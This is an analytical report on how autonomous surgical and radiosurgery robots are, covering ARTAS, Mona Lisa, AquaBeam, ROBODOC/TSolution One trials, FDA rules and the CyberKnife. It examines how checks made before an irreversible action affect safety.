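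ARTAS, sold by Venus Concept, harvests hair follicles for transplants from a part of the scalp where hair grows thickly. Staff trim the hair there and stretch the skin to keep it flat and fairly still. The robot's cameras then map the follicles, and the software picks which ones to take and lines up a small punch with the angle of each hair. According to the maker's description, which Lee and colleagues quote, it tracks each follicle and adjusts when the patient moves. The doctor sets the area and the limits beforehand. The claim that the system uses machine learning comes from the company's marketing, not from the system's FDA summary, so the level 3 grade may be slightly too high.

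Doctors can't restore a ruined follicle, so each punch in a hair transplant is irreversible. But a transplant takes hundreds or thousands of punches, and someone can inspect the early ones. Suppose a bad adjustment ruins 30% of follicles. A doctor who examines the first 20 would see at least two ruined ones more than 99% of the time, and could stop after losing about six. Without the check, a session of 1,000 would lose about 300. Splitting an irreversible job into many small steps makes most of the damage avoidable if someone checks the early steps.

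The Mona Lisa, from Biobot, helps a doctor take samples of the prostate to test for cancer. Ultrasound shows the gland well but often not the tumour, so doctors commonly mark suspicious areas on an MRI scan in advance, and software overlays the scan on the live ultrasound. The system proposes where to take samples, and the doctor can change the plan. The robot aims from a fixed pivot point so that several needles can go through the same channel in the skin. It positions a guide that sets the needle's direction and a stopper that sets its depth, and the doctor pushes the needle in.

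This division of labour hardly fits the level 3 label. Lee and colleagues describe the robot as executing the plan, but it only aims the guide. The aiming is completely reversible, because the doctor can check the proposed line on the ultrasound and have the robot move the guide again. A person still takes the irreversible step. Checking afterwards is much less reliable than checking the aim beforehand, because a sample without cancer cells can mean either that the patient has no cancer or that the needle missed it.

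| | AquaBeam | ARTAS | Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Prostate, with the instrument clamped in place | Stretched patch of scalp | Prostate, reached along planned lines |
| Live imaging | Ultrasound and a scope | Cameras | Ultrasound |
| What the doctor settles beforehand | A map of tissue to remove | Donor area and limits | The sampling plan |
| Who takes the irreversible step | Robot | Robot | Doctor |
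| Many small repeated units | No, one continuous removal | Yes | Yes |

All three machines have a bounded site, live imaging and a plan that a doctor settles first. Repetition helps in hair harvesting and biopsy, but AquaBeam works without it. It seems the site can be hard or soft, as long as it stays where the image shows it for the time the machine needs. This fits the earlier definition of predictability, under which a task is graded after its usual preparation, here the clamping or stretching.

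The shared features may not predict autonomy, because they come from looking only at the machines above level 1. Many of the 42 robots at level 1 also work with live imaging at a well-defined site. Showing that the features predict autonomy would require grading the level 1 tasks in the same way and finding the features less often there. The features look necessary on this evidence, but it does not show that they are enough.

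Stitching is the obvious challenge, because it consists of small repeated units, a surgeon can approve the positions beforehand, and cameras show the site. Part of the explanation is that each stitch moves the tissue where the next one will go. Another part may be that the result depends on the weakest stitch, whereas the result of a hair transplant is the sum of its grafts. If a machine gets each unit right 99% of the time, independently of the others, 20 hair grafts yield 19.8 good ones on average, and losing one matters little. Twenty stitches around a join in the bowel would all be sound only 82% of the time, and a single bad one may leak.

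Authorisation alone doesn't make any of the three machines "deployed" as defined earlier, because it doesn't show that a machine is still in routine use or give a complication rate to compare with surgery by hand.

### Surgeon control as the FDA's condition

The FDA has cleared surgical robots on the understanding that a surgeon controls them. *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices*, a 2015 FDA discussion paper, describes them as devices that enable a surgeon to control and move instruments through small incisions. *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, an FDA page for patients and doctors, says such a device "is not actually a robot" because it can't operate without direct human control. Some FDA product classifications also specify a surgeon. One covers robotic arms whose instruments are "controlled by a qualified surgeon", so a machine that moved the instruments on its own would presumably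 fall outside it.

Other statements from the agency seem inconsistent with this. In August 2026 Agler defined autonomous medical devices as ones that perform tasks or make decisions with little or no human intervention, and the examples included surgical robots with "autonomous assistance features". The agency's older language probably describes remote-controlled keyhole robots, which make up most of the market, and never suited machines that cut along an approved plan.

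A robot's legal category matters more than the word used to describe it. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and has treated every robot in the census as Class II, or moderate risk. Agler warned manufacturers that adding autonomy to a Class II device can mean it needs premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices. According to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, the FDA takes about 90 days to review a 510(k) and 180 to 360 days to review a premarket approval application, which also requires a pivotal clinical trial, a large trial of whether the treatment works. Lee and colleagues worry that the extra cost would shut out small companies and specialties with small markets.

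A manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to build a machine that requires the surgeon to approve everything, whether or not approval makes the machine safer. This seriously weakens the census as evidence for the three task properties. Every level 2 and level 3 robot on the list has a surgeon who reviews what it will do. That may be because checks before commitment make irreversible actions acceptable, or because the rules make any other design slow and expensive to sell. The two explanations overlap, since the FDA presumably has its rules because it thinks the checks reduce risk. But the absence of level 4 robots does not by itself show that level 4 is unsafe.

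The 510(k) route can also allow autonomy to increase gradually. Each new device only has to resemble an earlier one, so after enough small steps the latest device may be far more complex than the first. Lee and colleagues call this "predicate creep", and it suggests that the formal limit on autonomy is less strict than it appears.

### The draft guidance and the December 2026 workshop

On 24 September 2026, the FDA listed a draft guidance on surgical robots and a public workshop on autonomous surgical robots (*CDRH New*, 2026). Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that the 50-page draft describes what the FDA wants in an application, including clinical data and evidence on delays between command and movement, instrument control, cybersecurity and training.

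Medmarc, which insures device companies, reports in *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) that the FDA's draft guidance on surgical robots excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room. The draft applies to robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner, though the FDA thinks some of the advice may be relevant to the excluded robots. Medmarc believes this is the first formal guidance on surgical robots from the FDA's device centre, more than 30 years after a robot first helped with a hip replacement in California.

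The draft's phrase "control or supervision" seems to include AquaBeam, because a surgeon supervises the machine while it cuts. But according to Medmarc's summary, the draft also describes the devices it covers as teleoperated, meaning that a person moves the instruments from a console, and nobody moves AquaBeam's water jet that way. It is therefore unclear whether the draft covers AquaBeam, and the same is true of bone mills.

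The FDA has made finishing this guidance one of its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Industry and patient groups have asked for narrower cybersecurity requirements and for answers about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Whatever the final text, a company whose robot makes its own decisions will probably still have to negotiate with the agency, case by case, over what evidence it must provide.

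The workshop took place on 2 and 3 December. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to help the agency weigh the benefits and risks of such devices by sharing their experience of them. According to Medmarc, the programme included terminology, technical considerations and future policy, also for devices that are not yet on sale. The FDA is still discussing terminology, so it is not close to having a settled standard for these devices.

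Agler's list of the risks of autonomy gives some idea of what the standard might address, and the risks match the three task properties quite well. A system may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or changing conditions, which is a problem of predictability. It may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt, which matters most when the action is irreversible. Clinicians may also defer to the machine when it is wrong, or lose track of what it is doing, which makes the human check less effective than it appears on paper. Agler also lists a risk that the three properties don't cover, that users may distrust the machine and reject it even when it is right.

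In August 2026, the FDA proposed a simpler scheme for generative AI. According to the law firm Covington (2026), it would judge risk by how strongly the software directs or takes an action and by the consequences of a wrong output. These two criteria could not separate bone milling from bowel stitching, since in both the machine acts and a mistake is serious. The tasks differ in how well someone can check the plan beforehand.

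A robot that makes its own medical decisions comes close to practising medicine, which medical societies oversee. Yang and colleagues therefore suggested that the FDA could certify the design as safe while the robot would also need a licence or certificate as a surgeon, though nobody has had to try this yet.

Another US agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, announced in August 2026 that it would spend up to $175.3 million over five years, partly on autonomous robots that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. The necessity account predicts that this task will be automated early, whereas the task-property account predicts that it will come late. The funding doesn't show which account is right, because it reflects what the agency thinks patients need, not whether the robots work.

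Researchers also choose their targets mainly by need and money. Wachs (2026), in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*, reports on a meeting of clinicians, engineers, companies and federal agencies in Indianapolis in December 2025. The organisers asked one group which operations best suited autonomous robots, and suggested cost efficiency, complexity, surgeon workload and number of cases as criteria. Only complexity is even loosely related to predictability, and the organisers did not suggest reversibility or ease of checking. Participants also said that gaps in regulatory pathways and standard evaluation methods hold these machines back.

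### What the census leaves out

The census counts each robot model once, however often hospitals use it. Intuitive's da Vinci, a level 1 robot, was used in more than 3.1 million procedures in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide, but it counts the same as a robot that only a handful of clinics own. The 86% at level 1 is therefore a share of models, and the share of operations could be very different.

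The count also doesn't include outcomes. The FDA cleared keyhole robots for operations such as hysterectomy and prostate removal based on 30 days of patient follow-up, and it warns that no one has established their effect on cancer survival. The agency also receives reports of malfunctions and injuries after a device goes on sale, but these can be duplicate, incomplete or wrong, and it is often hard to tell whether the device caused the harm. Without the number of operations performed, the reports can't be used to calculate a rate.

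Lee and colleagues defined a surgical robot as an electromechanical system for surgery, which excludes radiation machines, implants and software. The excluded categories include some of the most autonomous devices in medicine. Agler's first examples of autonomy were insulin pumps that adjust their own doses and implants that detect and correct abnormal heart rhythms, neither of which waits for a doctor to approve each action. The finding that no cleared surgical robot exceeds level 3 therefore does not hold for medical devices in general.

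The search may have missed some high-risk robots. Lee and colleagues analysed Class II devices and took full downloads only from the 510(k) and De Novo databases. A robot autonomous enough to need premarket approval would be in neither database, so only the keyword search could have found it. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that level 4 and level 5 robots may need premarket approval. If so, their method was least likely to find robots at those levels.

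The census also leaves out machines that were never authorised, whatever the reason. A stitching robot could be missing because the FDA turned it down, its developers never applied, or no company thought hospitals would buy it.

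## Bone milling: clinical trials and thirty years of use

The TSolution One, the bone-milling robot that the census placed at level 3, began as ROBODOC, which first cut a patient's thigh bone in 1992. By 2017 surgeons had used it for more than 17,000 hip replacements, according to *Robotics in Total Hip Arthroplasty* (Bullock, Brown and colleagues, 2022). Researchers have tested it in randomised trials, and German hospitals adopted it eagerly and then dropped it, so its record is a good test of whether a predictable setting and a check beforehand can make an irreversible task safe for a machine. These safeguards worked fairly well for the bone, but much of the harm was to the surrounding muscles, tendons and nerves, which the plan leaves out.

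### How an active robot cuts bone

In a knee replacement, the surgeon trims the worn ends of the thigh bone and shin bone and caps them with artificial parts. In a hip replacement, the surgeon hollows out the top of the thigh bone for the stem of the implant and reshapes the socket in the pelvis. Surgeons usually make these cuts with saws, rasps and mechanical guides, but an active robot makes the cuts itself.

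*THINK surgical TSolution-One (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes how the robot prepares a knee. The patient first has a CT scan, from which software builds a three-dimensional model of the leg. The surgeon then spends 15 to 20 minutes placing virtual implants on the model until the hip, knee and ankle line up. Nothing irreversible has happened yet, so the surgeon can change the plan as often as necessary.

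In the operating theatre, the surgeon secures the leg in a holder, opens the knee, and drives a pin through each bone. A frame joins these pins to the robot to hold the bones still relative to it, and monitors on the bones detect any movement. The surgeon then touches a series of landmarks with a probe so that the software can work out how the plan fits the real leg, a step called registration. The robot mills both bones under a stream of cooling water, and the surgeon can stop the cutter with a button. Afterwards, the surgeon adjusts the ligaments, checks that the implant parts fit, and cements them in place.

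Registration is a fitting problem. In the simplest version, $p_i$ are points on the scan, $q_i$ are the same points as the surgeon touches them, and the software looks for the rotation $R$ and shift $t$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert R\,p_i + t - q_i \rVert^2.$$

A small total means that the two sets of points have the same shape, but the plan may still be in the wrong place. If every touched point is 2 mm out in the same direction, the fit will look perfect and every cut will be 2 mm out. A rotation error of 1 degree moves a cut by about 1.7 mm at a distance of 10 cm from the axis of rotation.

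Early hip patients had a minor procedure within 24 hours before surgery to place metal pins in the thigh bone, which gave the software exact points to match. The version the FDA cleared in 2008 could match touched points to the surface of the bone, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness K072629* (2008). The clearance covers patients in whom "rigid anatomical structures can be referenced", so the robot's official conditions of use include predictability.

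### Where the predictability ends

"Bones don't bend," the robotics researcher Aleks Attanasio says in Knowable Magazine's *Handing the surgeon's scalpel to a robot*. But the leg can move, so the scan is a good guide only while the clamps hold the leg in place.

Schulz and colleagues reported on 97 hip replacements with ROBODOC. Shenoy and Nathwani (2017), in *Evidence for robots*, give the rate of technical complications as 9.3%, or nine operations. In five of them, the movement monitors paused the cutting as designed, and the surgeon registered the bone again and continued. Of the other four patients, two had a cracked thigh bone, and the cutter damaged the rim of the third's hip socket and the bony knob at the top of the fourth's thigh bone.

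A bad registration is harder to detect than leg movement. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, note that robots typically carry out a plan without an independent check of the registration, so any error is reproduced in the bone unless the system or the surgeon detects it. One automated check, for matching flat X-ray images to a three-dimensional scan, failed in over 6% of cases. People who judged such matches by eye did better than chance, but not well enough to rely on. Knee robots register differently, but the surgeon still has to trust a match computed by software. Checks before cutting are therefore strong for the plan but weaker for its alignment with the patient.

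Liow and colleagues explain that the TSolution One can't distinguish between types of tissue. It cuts whatever lies in the planned path, so the surgeon has to hold muscles and tendons out of the way or stop the cutter in time. The surroundings of the task are therefore only partly predictable. Soft tissue is the biggest gap, and protecting it depends on the surgeon's vigilance.

### The hip trials

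In 2003, Honl and colleagues published the trial that most damaged ROBODOC's reputation. They randomly assigned 154 patients to hip replacement by robot or by hand, with 80 in the hand group, and followed them for up to two years. Shenoy and Nathwani report that the robot was better at what it was designed to do, leaving patients' legs closer to equal length and the stems straighter. Patients in the robot group also scored better on a hip-function scale at six and twelve months, but not at 24 months.

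Complications were much more common with the robot. Ron, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, report that 18% of the robot group had a dislocated hip, compared with 4% of the manual group, and that 15% of the robot group needed revision surgery, compared with 3% of the manual group. Eight of the nine revisions in the robot group were for repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp, while both revisions in the manual group were for infection. Operations took 107 minutes on average with the robot and 82 by hand.

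These percentages appear to leave out the patients whose surgeons had to abandon the robot. If 80 of the 154 patients had manual surgery, 74 were in the robot group, and surgeons converted 18% of those operations, or 13, to manual ones. That leaves 61, which is exactly the number on which the complication rates rest. The manual group has 78 patients in the analysis, so nobody moved the converted patients there either. The proper comparison would keep all 74 in the robot group. The converted patients' outcomes are missing, but it's possible to work out the extremes:

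| | Robot, as reported (61) | Robot, if no converted patient had the problem (74) | Robot, if every converted patient did (74) | By hand (78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislocation | 11 (18%) | 11 (15%) | 24 (32%) | 3 (4%) |
| Revision | 9 (15%) | 9 (12%) | 22 (30%) | 2 (3%) |

The omission makes the exact rates unreliable, but the robot does clearly worse in every column.

Muscle damage is the most likely reason for the dislocations and limping. The muscles around the hip hold the joint in place and keep the pelvis level during walking, so injuring them could cause both problems. Healio (2005), an orthopaedic press account of the German experience, attributes muscle damage to the robot's cutters and retractors, and nerve problems to long, rigid clamping of the leg. Researchers also found weaker hip muscles after operations with CASPAR, a similar German active robot.

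Other trials of ROBODOC in the hip had better results. Bullock and colleagues report a trial, begun in 1993 with 150 patients in each group, that found no difference in function or length of stay and better placement of the stem with the robot. In a comparison of 156 hips by Nishihara and colleagues, five thigh bones cracked during manual surgery, significantly more than with the robot. *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found no significant difference in revisions across five trials of robotic against manual hip replacement. It counted 13 revisions after robotic surgery and 8 after manual surgery. By the counts in Ron and colleagues' review, nine of the 13 came from Honl's trial, and without that trial there would be four robotic revisions and six manual ones.

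Honl's result may therefore be due as much to how one team exposed the hip as to the robot. Surgeons in Osaka who used ROBODOC to remove old bone cement from 19 thigh bones held the main hip muscle firmly aside before milling. *Cement Removal from the Femur Using the ROBODOC System* (Yamamura, Nakamura and colleagues, 2013) reports no fractures or nerve palsy in these patients, but 19 operations without a comparison group can't show that holding the muscle aside made the difference. The robot couldn't protect the muscle in either place, so the outcome depended on the surgical team.

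### The knee trials

Surgeons began using ROBODOC on knees in 2000. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* (Netravali, Shen and colleagues, 2013) describes the first 100 patients, whom Martin Börner operated on in Frankfurt. The leg's alignment matched the plan exactly in 97 patients and was within 1 degree of it in the other three. Surgeons converted five operations to manual ones because of technical problems. The series is better evidence of accuracy than of benefit, because it had no comparison group and the review was co-written by one of ROBODOC's inventors and employees of the company that then owned it.

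How often a surgeon has to give up on the robot is a useful measure of predictability, because it counts the cases in which the prepared setting wasn't good enough. Reports differ a lot:

| Series | Joint and robot | Operations | Not completed by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honl | Hip, ROBODOC | 74 | 13 (18%) |
| Börner | Knee, ROBODOC | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Chun | Knee, ROBODOC | 100 | 22 (22%) |
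| Liow | Knee, ROBODOC | 31 | 3 (10%) |
| Siebert | Knee, CASPAR | 70 | 1 (1%) |

Two papers give different sizes for the study by Chun and colleagues. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* (Nogalo, Meena and colleagues, 2022) lists 62 knees, which would make the rate 35%. But Netravali and colleagues describe 100 consecutive planned operations, and Nogalo and colleagues' own percentages and totals only work with 100. The 62 is probably a mistake or a subgroup.

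Chun and colleagues also recorded that surgeons stopped two operations at the planning stage, five after the patient was under anaesthetic, five after opening the knee, and ten after milling had begun. They therefore stopped 12 of the 22 before the robot had removed any bone, which is how a check before commitment should work. Of the 88 operations that reached milling, surgeons stopped 10 (11%) partway through. Only one of the 22 patients had a complication, partial damage to the tendon below the kneecap.

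Stopping the robot midway is less dangerous than it sounds, because most of the bone it has removed would have had to come out anyway, and the surgeon can finish with a saw. But it still carries risk. After the team abandoned the robot during surgery on one of Liow and colleagues' patients, the shin implant ended up too far to the outer side, and the patient needed another operation 20 months later.

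In most randomised trials in the knee, the robot aligned the leg better but patients didn't notice a difference. Song and colleagues assigned 50 patients to ROBODOC and 50 to manual surgery. The line from hip to ankle was at least 3 degrees off in 12 of the manual knees and none of the robotic ones. Pain and function scores were no different, and the operation took 25 minutes longer with the robot.

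Kim and colleagues ran by far the largest trial. Nogalo and colleagues list 975 robotic and 990 manual knees in it, with operations averaging 97 and 69 minutes. *Computer and robotic*, a review of outcomes, gives 15-year results for 724 knees in each group, about a quarter fewer than Nogalo and colleagues list, and shows no difference in how long the implants lasted. Kim and colleagues advised against widespread use of the robot because of the extra time and expense.

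Even this trial can't rule out a modest benefit or harm. If 2% of implants fail in each group of 724 knees, chance alone could produce a gap of 1.4 percentage points, so the trial could fail to detect an increase in the failure rate from 2% to 3% with the robot.

Surgeons delegated to the robot the part of the work that someone can check, and kept the rest. Someone can see from an X-ray whether the robot followed the plan, but it may take a decade to find out whether the plan was right. Netravali and colleagues note that studies disagree about how much a perfectly straight leg matters. Bone milling therefore scores high on verifiability if the task is to make a specified cut, and much lower if it is to give the patient a good knee.

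### Germany, the courts and the FDA

ROBODOC's inventors were an orthopaedic surgeon, William Bargar, and a veterinarian, Hap Paul. They first used it on a patient on 7 November 1992 in Sacramento, according to Sutter Health's *How a Robot Made Medical History in Sacramento 30 Years Ago*. But its main market was Germany. An accident hospital in Frankfurt signed a contract to buy one in May 1994, and a German testing body certified the machine the same year. Caetano (2008) writes that the hospital prided itself on being the first in the world to use a robot routinely, and that it told patients on its website there were no robot-specific complications. About 10,000 patients in Germany had ROBODOC operations between 1994 and 2004, according to Caetano da Rosa's history of the machine, *Robodoc*.

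By the definition used here, ROBODOC was deployed in Germany by the late 1990s, because it had a certificate and hospitals used it every day. Evidence about its safety came later. According to Healio, nerve injuries, persistent pain and limping took a long time to appear in the medical literature, partly because hospitals had adopted the robot without studying it prospectively. Honl's trial came out nine years after the Frankfurt purchase. By 2005, German hospitals had almost completely stopped using the robot.

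The medical service of the German health insurers investigated 44 malpractice allegations and published the results in *Konsequenzen des Evidenzberichts und der Einzelfallbewertung der Methode Robodoc für die Begutachtungspraxis* (2005). Its literature review found no proven benefit and some signs of more frequent complications. In the individual cases, it found all the usual complications of hip surgery and none specific to the robot. This second finding does little to support the Frankfurt website, because a dislocated hip looks the same whether a robot or a surgeon milled the bone. If a robot raises the dislocation rate from 4% to 18%, each case will still look ordinary, and only a comparison of rates will reveal the problem.

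One patient's claim reached Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (*VI ZR 323/04*, 2006). Surgeons had operated on her for five and a half hours in 1995 and placed the implant exactly, but she was left with nerve damage that impaired her leg and foot. The court accepted that using ROBODOC was not in itself an error, but held that her doctors should have told her expressly that a new method might carry unknown risks. She still lost, because they had warned her about nerve damage as a risk of ordinary hip surgery, and that was the harm she suffered.

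Eight German patients also sued the manufacturer, Integrated Surgical Systems, in California. *Surgical Robots*, from AORN, the association of operating-room nurses, reports that the company ceased operations after a court dismissed the case. *Integrated Surgical Systems Inc* (2008), a blog post on the company, gives lawsuits and lack of funding as the reasons. Neither of these two cases led to a judgment against the robot or its users, so if liability harmed ROBODOC, it probably did so through legal costs, bad publicity and nervous investors. The long wait for US approval probably also hurt the company. In an interview with Comstock's, a Sacramento business magazine, one of the people behind the company says that being the first to seek FDA approval for an autonomous surgical robot had a large effect on its finances.

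A new owner bought ROBODOC in 2007, and the FDA cleared it for hip replacement on 6 August 2008, nearly 16 years after the first operation. The company, by then called Curexo, became THINK Surgical in 2014 and renamed the robot TSolution One. In Japan, Yamamura and colleagues had kept operating with the robot until 2006, and AuntMinnie's *ISS sells 10 image-guided surgery robots in Japan* records the sale of ten machines to a single hospital group. The task was the same in Japan as in Germany, so its properties can't explain why German hospitals gave up the robot while Japanese ones were still using it.

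### Why the less autonomous robot spread further

Mako is the best-known haptic robot. Robots of this type, which many papers call "semi-active", leave the cutter in the surgeon's hand. Mako also starts from a CT scan, a plan and registration, for which the surgeon touches 32 points on each bone. The surgeon usually attaches a tracker to the bone for a camera to follow, instead of clamping the bone to the robot. The surgeon can alter the plan during the operation, so an unexpected finding doesn't always require abandoning the robot.

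Mako was first used in a hip operation in 2010, 18 years after ROBODOC, and by 2022 it was the most widely used joint-replacement robot in the world, according to Bullock and colleagues. ROBODOC's planning station was still in use then, but every study since 2018 in Ron and colleagues' review was of Mako. Robots of any kind spread slowly. In a nationwide database covering 2010 to 2017, Ofa and colleagues found that only 0.7% of knee replacements were robotic (5,228 of about 755,000). *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes knee robots as now widely adopted, and as "predominantly assistive rather than autonomous".

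Better results for patients don't obviously explain Mako's lead. Ron and colleagues found 13 studies that compared robotic and manual hip replacement after at least two years, and five reported better patient scores with a robot. Only two of the 13 were randomised, and both tested ROBODOC. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty*, a 2026 review, gives most weight to a study of more than 16,000 matched patients in which 0.09% of the robotic group and 0.39% of the manual group were readmitted with a dislocation. That is one fewer readmission for every 333 patients, but matching can't remove every difference between hospitals with and without a robot. In the *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty*, also from 2026, 93% of delegates agreed that robots do not significantly reduce dislocations.

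The evidence comparing active robots with haptic ones is indirect so far, and a trial of one against the other would help. Chen, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Survivorship in robotic total knee arthroplasty compared with conventional total knee arthroplasty*, note that researchers have hardly investigated whether implants last longer with one design than with the other. The two designs cut the same bones in the knee, but in the hip ROBODOC mills the thigh bone and Mako mainly prepares the socket.

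A safety difference between active and haptic robots would most likely show up in soft-tissue injuries. A surgeon holding the cutter can feel resistance and pull back at once, whereas a surgeon watching an active robot has to notice the danger and press a button. Nogalo and colleagues conclude that active robots cause more accidental injuries in the knee. Their table lists seven such injuries among 82 patients in two studies of active robots, and one among 111 in a study of a haptic robot. But the table includes only studies that reported an injury, so it leaves out the 975 robotic knees in Kim's trial. The explanation is plausible, but these figures are too selective to establish it.

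Nogalo and colleagues also found abandoned operations only with active robots, but they left out partial knee replacements. Netravali and colleagues mention a partial knee replacement in which registration failed with Mako, a haptic robot, and the surgeon finished by hand. Haptic robots probably do fail less often than active ones, since they don't need a rigid clamp, but their failure rate isn't zero.

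Active and haptic robots don't differ clearly in operating time or cost. Active robots added 25 and 28 minutes to the operation in the trials by Song and Kim. Haptic robots added between 4 and 30 minutes in the six studies that Nogalo and colleagues list. Liow and colleagues paid 800,000 dollars for their TSolution One and about 1,500 dollars more per patient, and Netravali and colleagues give the same 800,000 dollars as the upper end of the price range for orthopaedic robots in general.

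I suspect a more important reason is that the extra autonomy saves so little. The surgeon has to stand beside an active robot the whole time, and Liow and colleagues also needed a company technician in the room. In Yamamura and colleagues' operations, the robot milled for an average of 34 minutes out of 267. So even perfect autonomous milling would free nobody to do anything else, and it would affect only about an eighth of the operation. This fits the necessity hypothesis, provided that a haptic robot cuts about as accurately as an active one.

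Surgeons' need for help also partly explains why Mako started with partial knee replacements, which are hard to align by hand. In a small randomised trial of an earlier haptic robot, all 13 robotic partial knees were within 2 degrees of the plan, compared with 6 of 15 manual ones. Bell and colleagues later found a similar advantage for Mako in a trial of 139 patients. Surgeons had less need for ROBODOC, which started with hip replacement, one of the most successful operations in medicine even when done manually. An Australian registry reports a hip revision rate of 4.4% after ten years.

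Business incentives also played a part. Stryker, which makes implants, bought Mako in 2013 and had its own hip implants running on the robot by 2015, so each robot could help sell Stryker's implants. The TSolution One accepts implants from several manufacturers, which is convenient for surgeons but gives no single implant maker the same reason to promote it. THINK Surgical, which took over ROBODOC, has since brought out the TMINI, the handheld bone-cutting tool that the census placed at level 2. This suggests a clear market preference for robots that the surgeon holds, though the reason could be safety, convenience or price.

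Sales figures mix all these causes and can't show how much any one of them contributed. A trial of a robot against a surgeon keeps the task the same and changes who does it, so it can measure harm but can't show what would happen if the task were less predictable or easier to undo. Comparing parts of the same operation is more informative. The robots were accurate on bone, where the surroundings were predictable and the surgeon had checked the plan, but did worse on the tissue beside it, where neither was true. That pattern fits the task-property account, although researchers noticed it after the fact and nobody designed a trial to test it.

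Lu and colleagues are now trying to make milling more autonomous in a way that would weaken one safeguard, the surgeon's approval of the whole cutting path in advance. They trained an AI model on data from 21 knee replacements to select the robot's next movement from the scan, the camera images and the position of the bones. In seven bench trials on an artificial knee, it succeeded 86% of the time on average. Because the path isn't fixed in advance, the software instead blocks certain commands, such as a cut before the tool is properly aligned. This rule would stop a cut attempted too early, but it wouldn't detect an alignment based on a faulty registration.

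## Radiosurgery: routine practice and accident records

Radiosurgery treats a tumour with narrow, intense beams of radiation from many directions, in one session or a handful. Staff cannot aim the beams by hand or stay beside the patient while they are on, so they cannot finish the treatment manually, as a surgeon can with a saw when a bone-milling robot stops partway. Although the dose cannot be undone, hospitals gave this task to machines decades ago. They rely mostly on checks that staff make before the beam goes on, and the accident records show how those checks can fail.

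### How a CyberKnife treats a tumour

The CyberKnife, made by Accuray, is a linear accelerator (a machine that produces a beam of high-energy X-rays) mounted on a six-jointed industrial robot arm. John Adler, a neurosurgeon at Stanford, had trained with Lars Leksell, who introduced a rigid head frame in 1951 to keep patients still. Adler wanted a machine that didn't need the frame. *A glimpse into the CyberKnife robotic radiosurgery system* (Samadi Miandoab, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the first treatment to June 1994 and estimates that about 400,000 patients have been treated since.

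Treatment starts with a CT scan, on which clinicians outline the tumour and the nearby organs that radiation could damage. They then add a safety margin around the tumour, because it may not be exactly where the scan showed it. The margin exposes healthy tissue to the full dose. For a round tumour 20 mm across, a 4 mm margin makes the treated volume 2.7 times the tumour's volume, and a 10 mm margin makes it eight times.

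Next, a planner sets the dose that the target should receive and the most that each organ may receive, and software works backwards to the beams. Planners call this inverse planning. The dose at a point $i$ in the body is roughly

$$d_i = \sum_j D_{ij}\,w_j,$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the dose that beam $j$ gives that point per unit of beam time and $w_j$ is how long the beam stays on. The software looks for values of $w_j$, none of them negative, that bring the target up to the prescribed dose and keep the organs below their limits. As Gerlach and Schlaefer (2022), in *Robotic Systems in Radiotherapy and Radiosurgery*, explain, these aims conflict, so the planner has to settle for a compromise.

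Staff position the patient on a couch and leave the room. Two X-ray cameras at right angles image the patient, and software compares the images with artificial X-rays computed from the planning scan. Staff first align the patient manually, and the system then refines the alignment. During treatment it keeps taking images, and it pauses if the patient has shifted too far or moves erratically. For brain tumours, the system uses the skull as a landmark. For soft organs such as the liver, doctors often implant small metal markers beforehand.

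A tumour in the lung or liver also moves with each breath. The CyberKnife tracks it using three small lights on the patient's body, and a camera records their positions 26 times a second. X-rays show where the tumour is at several moments in the breathing cycle, and the software builds a model that relates the lights' positions to the tumour's. The lights alone then guide the arm, and a new X-ray every 30 to 60 seconds corrects the model.

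The arm also lags by 115 to 200 milliseconds, depending on the version. A tumour that travels 15 mm up and down every four seconds moves at up to 12 mm a second, and at that speed the beam would trail it by 1.4 to 2.4 mm. The software therefore predicts the tumour's position slightly ahead, which works because breathing repeats. This makes the task's predictability medium.

Gerlach and Schlaefer give the accuracy of the whole chain, from scan to beam, as better than 0.95 mm in tests on phantoms, which are dummies that stand in for a patient. For tumours that move with breathing, Accuray quotes a maximum error of 1.5 mm. Samadi Miandoab and colleagues collect varying results for moving tumours, including an average error of 0.3 mm for lung tumours (Nano and colleagues) and 1.8 mm for tumours with implanted markers (Winter and colleagues). The arm is off by about 0.1 mm, so most of the error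 comes from locating the target, as with bone milling.

The history partly supports the prediction that radiosurgery would reach the brain before the lung. The CyberKnife first treated brain tumours, in 1994, and gained breathing tracking with its third version in 2001. But hospitals with ordinary linear accelerators treat lung tumours without tracking, by switching the beam on only at certain points in the breath, asking patients to hold their breath, or enlarging the margin to between 5 and 10 mm, compared with 3 to 5 mm for the CyberKnife. A team can therefore still treat a tumour in less predictable surroundings by accepting more damage to healthy tissue.

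### Delegating a dose that nobody can take back

An ordinary linear accelerator also follows a computed plan while the staff wait outside, moving its beam around the patient on a rotating arm. Gerlach and Schlaefer point out that even these machines resemble robots, because the staff must control them remotely. A hospital choosing between a CyberKnife and an ordinary accelerator is therefore comparing two machines that deliver the dose by themselves.

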